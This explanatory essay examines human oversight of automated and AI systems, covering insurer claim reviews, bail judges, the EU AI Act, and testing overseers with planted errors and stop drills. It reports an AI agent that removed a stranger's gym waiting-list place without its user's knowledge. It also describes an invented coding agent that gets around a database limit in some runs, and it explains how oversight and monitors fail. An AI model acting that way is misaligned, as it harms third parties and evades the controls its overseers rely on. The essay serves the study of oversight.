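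The man moved up from fourth place to third. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that when he asked the assistant to undo the change, the booking system returned an error. Some accounts call the stranger's place a booking, but ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, calls it a place on the waiting list.

The man had set the goal but learned of the removal only afterwards, so he was out of the loop for that action. He was free to give his assistant any order, and it tried to obey. But neither of them could restore the place, because it was in the gym's system. An overseer may be able to stop an agent everywhere it works, but can often undo its actions only in systems the overseer controls.

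ASD recommended keeping a human in the loop to approve an agent's actions, particularly when those actions could affect other people. In this case, an approval prompt would have let the man refuse the removal, provided the prompt made clear that a stranger would lose their place. A booking system that checked whose reservation a user was cancelling would have protected the stranger without relying on the man.

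### Reviewers under pressure to agree

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software had flagged these claims because they were for tests or procedures the company wouldn't pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor then had to sign off on the denials. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 claims at once.

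These doctors were in the loop and had the permission and technical means to reject the software's result. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so they could have caught only errors that were obvious without reading the file. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine treatments and applied only after patients had received them. The investigation doesn't show how many denials were wrong, or whether a doctor who wanted to read every file would have got into trouble.

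A second investigation by the same two organisations, in 2024, gives more direct evidence about whether reviewers are free to intervene. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, said that managers had threatened to fire her for reviewing cases too slowly. Cigna tracked its doctors' output, and Day said she spent time checking nurses' recommendations because she found mistakes in them. Cigna replied that it doesn't let doctors rubber-stamp those recommendations and that it expects thorough and independent reviews. If Day's account is right, a doctor who reviewed cases as thoroughly as Cigna says it expects could miss the company's productivity targets.

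An employer can also penalise disagreement directly. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported on a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth that used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who strayed from the prediction risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and didn't determine coverage.

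A target like this also makes employees' agreement with the algorithm unreliable evidence that its predictions are good. If employees rarely depart from the predictions, a manager might conclude that the predictions are good, when the employees may just be protecting their jobs.

### Who takes the blame

When an overseer fails, people tend to ask what that person did wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

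One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The valve had in fact stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators.

The Tempe crash is a less clear-cut example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator deserved some of the blame because they could have watched the road, but they had no say in how Uber set up the car's braking.

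A company can also shift blame onto the machine. The researcher Kate Crawford calls this "accountability laundering" and, Ahmed reports, describes it as companies saying that the algorithm did it. In both cases, the people who designed the arrangement escape attention.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible if they have causal power, self-control and *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it. To be effective, the overseer must also want to reduce the risk, so on this account every effective overseer is morally responsible. A company that gives its overseer a broken control or no time to read therefore loses both the protection it wanted and much of its justification for blaming the overseer afterwards.

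Developers of AI agents could easily create roles in which people can stop an agent but can't tell when they should. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt or stop tasks at any point. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They want companies to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, expertise and authority for it.

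### When overriding makes things worse

Giving overseers more power helps only if they use it well. When a system chooses between two options, one right and one wrong, overrides raise accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of them. This gets harder as the system improves. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, the person has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, which is more than ten times its usual error rate.

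The next table shows this for an invented system that makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong.

| Overseer | Decisions overridden | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Chooses well | 40 | 24 | 16 | 42 |
| Chooses less well | 40 | 12 | 28 | 66 |

The overseer in the last row makes the results worse, despite being better than chance at spotting errors. Of the 40 decisions this person overrode, 12 (30%) were errors, compared with 5% of all decisions, but the other 28 were already correct.

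Many real decision-makers seem to be in this position. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, who had the same position and formal authority, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

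*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, found similar results for hiring managers, using data from 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The managers may have valued qualities that the test missed, but the researchers found no sign that these hires were more productive while they stayed.

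Overrides can also be unfair. In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

The record in child welfare is better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. A 2022 study of the same county by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone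 would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that the staff's decisions reduced it to 9%.

The Allegheny staff had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit the case. But most of the judges in the bail study used their own information badly, so having extra information isn't enough to justify an override.

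An overseer's authority should also depend on what the override does. Replacing a system's decision with one's own can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while holding an action for a second opinion usually only delays it. The low-threshold programmer from the earlier example was wrong in nearly every objection, so letting them substitute their own command each time would be reckless. But pausing 25 harmless commands to stop one that would destroy a customer database could be worthwhile. A company can therefore let many people pause an agent, as long as it can pause safely, and let only those whose past overrides have turned out well replace its decisions.

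## How could oversight be described and tested?

A company has to track how well people perform before it can reserve override rights for those with a good record. A label like "human in the loop" doesn't include that information. Several research groups have proposed describing oversight by the conditions an overseer has to meet.

### Conditions in place of positions

The best-known list, from Sterz and colleagues, includes causal power, self-control, epistemic access and *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Ordinary job demands can undermine these intentions. In one of their examples, a personnel manager must make sure that an AI hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but must also invite only the best candidates. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave it alone. Sterz and colleagues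 also warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand.

The four conditions nearly define success. A person will nearly always avert harm if they know it is coming, know how to avert it, can do so and want to. It is hard to find out whether a particular programmer would know these things, and the definition gives no procedure for doing so.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into parts that a company could check separately. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and intervention must be feasible at the time.

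They also separate oversight into layers. For a coding agent, *real-time* oversight means a programmer can stop a command. In *systemic* oversight, an engineer studies a month of logs and discovers that the agent often mishandles refunds. In *compliance* oversight, an officer checks that the company keeps to its contracts and the law. Some errors appear only across many decisions. If a hiring tool rejects one group of applicants too often, for example, someone who reviews single decisions is unlikely to notice.

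Gaube and colleagues turned this framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case exposed a design flaw in which two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might leave the job to the other. The trial didn't measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards.

Passi and Singh name four components of overseeing AI agents: knowing the system's abilities and limits, observing its work, controlling what it may do, and intervening in time. They found that people who build agents focus on intervention, and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. They also want companies that deploy agents to specify in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its passwords or order a rerun.

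Manheim and Homewood concentrate on the written record. Their form has seven fields, filled in here for a permission prompt.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Approval of each command |
| Timing and type | While the agent runs; human control |
| Risks addressed | Deleted customer records, unauthorised refunds |
| Human involvement | One programmer answers every prompt |
| Feasibility conditions | The programmer has time to read; no rule lets commands skip the prompt |
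| Failure modes | Approval fatigue; harm spread over several innocent-looking commands |
| Review plan | Every month, and whenever the agent or its tasks change |

The feasibility field is especially useful because it records assumptions that a later change could invalidate. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. The assumption fails once people use the car to transport children.

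The four proposals overlap a good deal, but each leaves something out.

| Question | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer see the problem? | Epistemic access | Information availability | Observation | Coverage |
| Will the overseer recognise it? | Epistemic access | Detection and interpretation | Knowledge | Detection |
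| Can the overseer act? | Causal power, self-control | Capability and feasibility | Control and intervention | Remediation |
| Does the overseer want to act? | Fitting intentions | Willingness, as part of capability | Not a separate component | Incentives, as a supporting condition |
| What is missing? | A way to measure the conditions | Error rates | A measure of success | Harm that the overseer adds |

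The last column uses coverage × detection × remediation, a simple metric that Manheim and Homewood suggest when nothing better exists. It is nearly the same as *s* × *d* × *a* × *t*, with the last two factors combined. All four proposals require the overseer to notice errors and to be able to act on them. None specifies how many errors the overseer must catch, which probably has to depend on the stakes.

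### What the law requires

European law contains both ways of thinking about oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Baum and Laux note that many people read this as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, a company could avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve".

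European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So having a bank employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

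Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts from the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that repairs a web shop's payment software. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can, as appropriate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
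- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are much closer to a list of conditions for oversight than to a position in the decision loop. But the Act only requires that people be able to oversee the system, and doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch. Sterz and colleagues also criticise it for combining a very specific requirement for a stop button with a very vague duty to understand the system. They point out that its list of what overseers must be able to do mentions the system's output but not its input. This is a serious gap because an overseer may need to know that a sensor is faulty, as the pilots of the 737 MAX needed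 to.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, 16% would get past both. The benefit shrinks if the same blurred photograph misleads both people.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. The rules will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

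The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't specify a human's position in the decision loop. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without approving every shot. The requirement's wording can apply to many weapons, but outsiders can't easily check whether a level of judgment is "appropriate". The directive also requires realistic testing, which gives outsiders more to check.

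In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff for the results. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it for public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

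His pessimism about people is too general, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected some of an algorithm's mistakes. But results that vary this much are a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency.

### Why compliance is hard to test

A regulator who wanted proof of effective oversight would have to decide what counts as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as "There is a stop button" or confirmation that the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how often they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

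Checklists require few resources, but a company can satisfy one without preventing any harm. Experiments give direct evidence, but they require people who know how to run them, and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them as staff and systems change. Some harms also lack an agreed standard, because definitions of fairness can conflict. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, a company could later justify almost any arrangement as the best possible.

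They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But this would miss arrangements that pass the checklist and still fail in practice. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had working cut-out switches, and an auditor could have confidently ticked that item. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the possible damage. If a failure could destroy a customer database, the company should test its overseers even when they pass every item on the checklist.

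### Seven measurements

A company could describe an oversight arrangement with a short profile:

1. the intervention window, compared with the time the overseer needs
2. the share of harmful actions that the overseer sees in time
3. the share of planted errors that the overseer catches, for each type of error
4. false alarms
5. the success rate and delay of stop drills
6. how much of the damage somebody can undo
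7. the overseer's workload.

A tester can use logs of past incidents to measure the window for intervention, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the point when the damage became permanent. The tester can also use them to check which harmful actions appeared on the overseer's screen in time to be stopped. To measure reversibility, the tester can delete some dummy records and see how many the company can restore.

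*Planted errors* test whether an overseer recognizes a problem and is willing to act on it. As in the Claude Code experiment, a tester inserts a harmful command that can't run and records whether the overseer objects. The overseer should have the usual screen, deadlines and number of agents. Errors should also be rare, because people catch a larger share of them when they are common.

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes a long time when those errors are rare. Suppose five programmers each review 100 commands a day, and one command in 200 is a planted error. The company collects two or three results a day and needs 40 working days to reach 100. A smaller test gives a less precise estimate. If the programmers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, compared with about 71% to 87% if they catch 80 of 100.

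The company should measure each type of error separately, since an average could hide the fact that a team catches every reckless deletion but no silent defects. It should also check a sample of the ordinary commands that people refused, to count false alarms.

In a *stop drill*, the tester tells the overseer at an unexpected moment to stop the agent, then measures the time until the agent's last action takes effect. The drill should include the conditions most likely to make the stop control fail, such as a full-sized inbox, an overseer who has only a phone, or an agent halfway through a database change. The tester should also check what state the system is in afterwards. A few successes don't show that the control is reliable, since one that fails one time in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row.

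### One coding agent, three arrangements

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose 1,000 runs of a coding agent, with no overseer and no limits, would cause damage that takes 2,000 hours to repair: 1,000 for deleted customer records, 400 for wrong repairs to the software, and 600 for silent defects. The company could run this agent in three ways.

| Measurement | In the loop: approves each command | On the loop: watches with a stop key | Out of the loop: sets a limit, reviews next morning |
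|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a deletion takes effect | As long as the programmer likes | 1 second | Nobody is present |
| Time needed to respond | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | Nobody is present |
| Harmful actions seen in time | 100% | 80% of wrong repairs and silent defects, no deletions | None |
| Planted deletions caught | 20% | None | None |
| Planted wrong repairs caught | 10% | 75% | 70%, next morning |
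| Planted silent defects caught | 5% | 25% | 30%, next morning |
| False alarms in 1,000 runs | 500 needless refusals | 48 needless stops | 35 harmless runs blocked by the limit |
| Stop drills | All succeed at once | 90% succeed, after 3 seconds on average | No one to stop the agent |
| Damage undone after review | No later review | No later review | Half, except for deletions |
| Programmer's time per run | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

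The programmer who approves each command sees everything but reads little of it. The watcher follows the work as a whole, so they notice more wrong repairs, but they can't stop a deletion. In the overnight arrangement, the programmer has barred the agent from the live database, which blocks 90% of the deletions. The agent gets around this limit in the other 10%.

A needless refusal takes up six minutes, a needless stop half an hour, and a blocked run two hours. The next table shows the repair time each arrangement saves over 1,000 runs.

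| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | 200 hours | 0 hours | 900 hours |
| Wrong repairs | 40 hours | 216 hours | 140 hours |
| Silent defects | 30 hours | 108 hours | 90 hours |
| Harm added by false alarms | −50 hours | −24 hours | −70 hours |
| Net harm prevented | 220 hours (11%) | 300 hours (15%) | 1,060 hours (53%) |

The programmer who went home prevented the most harm and the one at the permission prompt prevented the least, although ranking them by their position in the decision loop would give the opposite order.

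Most of the overnight arrangement's advantage comes from the limit, so the result doesn't show that it is better to go home. Without the limit, the overnight arrangement would save only 230 hours. If the programmer at the prompt used the same limit, the saving there would rise from 220 hours to 870. A more attentive programmer, who refused 80% of the deletions at the prompt, would save 820 hours without any limit.

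The profile also helps the company decide whether to add permission prompts. If it already had the limit and the morning review, adding the prompts would save about 22 more hours of repairs. But at 50 prompts per run and ten seconds per prompt, the programmer would spend 139 hours answering them. The company would do better to spend that time on a more careful morning review, or on closing the gap in the limit.

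### Objections to profiles

Profiles take much more work to produce than labels. A small business may have nobody who can design a planted-error test, and Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance could keep such businesses from using AI at all. But a company doesn't have to measure everything at once. A stop drill takes minutes, and if the control doesn't work, there is little point in measuring how quickly people reach for it. An agent's developer could also supply planted errors, but customers would still have to run the test with their own staff, because the results depend on who is reading the prompts.

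Planted errors may not resemble real ones, because testers plant the mistakes they can think of, which are often the ones overseers can think of too. Manheim and Homewood list an excessive focus on easily tested failures among the ways that checks before deployment go wrong. Testers can reduce this problem by planting errors taken from real incidents and near misses. They can also thoroughly audit a random sample of approved commands, which can reveal kinds of error that nobody planted. Even so, a detection rate describes only the errors in the test, so a company shouldn't present it as the chance of catching a new kind of error.

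People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The company can reduce this problem by telling staff that it plants errors but not when. Some airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted errors may make people more careful, but if the company keeps planting them, that extra care becomes part of the everyday oversight the test is meant to measure. Results will be misleading if managers punish every miss, since staff can protect themselves by refusing anything unfamiliar. The company could detect this by counting false alarms.

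Finally, a simple label helps to assign responsibility. Everyone involved should know who has to approve a command and what happens if that person is asleep, and a label makes this clearer than a page of percentages. The label should therefore stay at the top of the profile, next to a person's name, but the company needs the rest of the profile to use it as evidence of safety. Manheim and Homewood think that a claim of oversight can't be distinguished from "safety-washing", or false reassurance, unless it comes with a clear explanation of why the oversight is sufficient.

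### When something else should do part of the job

Some profiles will show that a person can't do the task. If harm occurs in one second and people need eight to respond, training won't close the gap. A car's fuel injection, for example, is far too fast for a driver to supervise, so engineers build limits into the controller. Built-in limits also suit dangers that can be defined exactly in advance, such as a hospital infusion pump exceeding the highest safe dose.

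Limits work less well when the right action depends on the situation. Manheim and Homewood point out that a limit can replace human supervision only if its designers have accounted for every relevant scenario. It is simple to bar an agent from the customer database, but hard to write a fixed rule that separates justified refunds from mistaken ones. A cap on the refund amount would still limit the damage from mistakes.

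An automated check can handle more varied cases, and it doesn't tire. In the experiment with Claude Code, the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which is a good reason to let a check review routine commands. A company should still test the check with its own planted errors and count the false alarms, just as it would for a person. It should look in particular at errors that the agent and the check are both likely to miss, since similar AI models may have the same weaknesses.

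Article 14 is compatible with this division of work. It directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. People would then spend less time on routine approvals and more on reviewing unusual cases, samples of approved work and the limits themselves. They would keep reviewing the limits for as long as the agent is in service.

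Organizations can use the same measurements to decide how much freedom to give an agent. Zhu and Cai propose *justified delegation*, which means letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority is bounded, failures are detected, recovery is safe and human control is workable. A company could first let its coding agent change a test copy of the shop, and give it access to the live payment software only after tests with planted errors and stop drills had gone well there. If a new version of the agent made different mistakes, the company would have to repeat the tests rather than rely on the old results.
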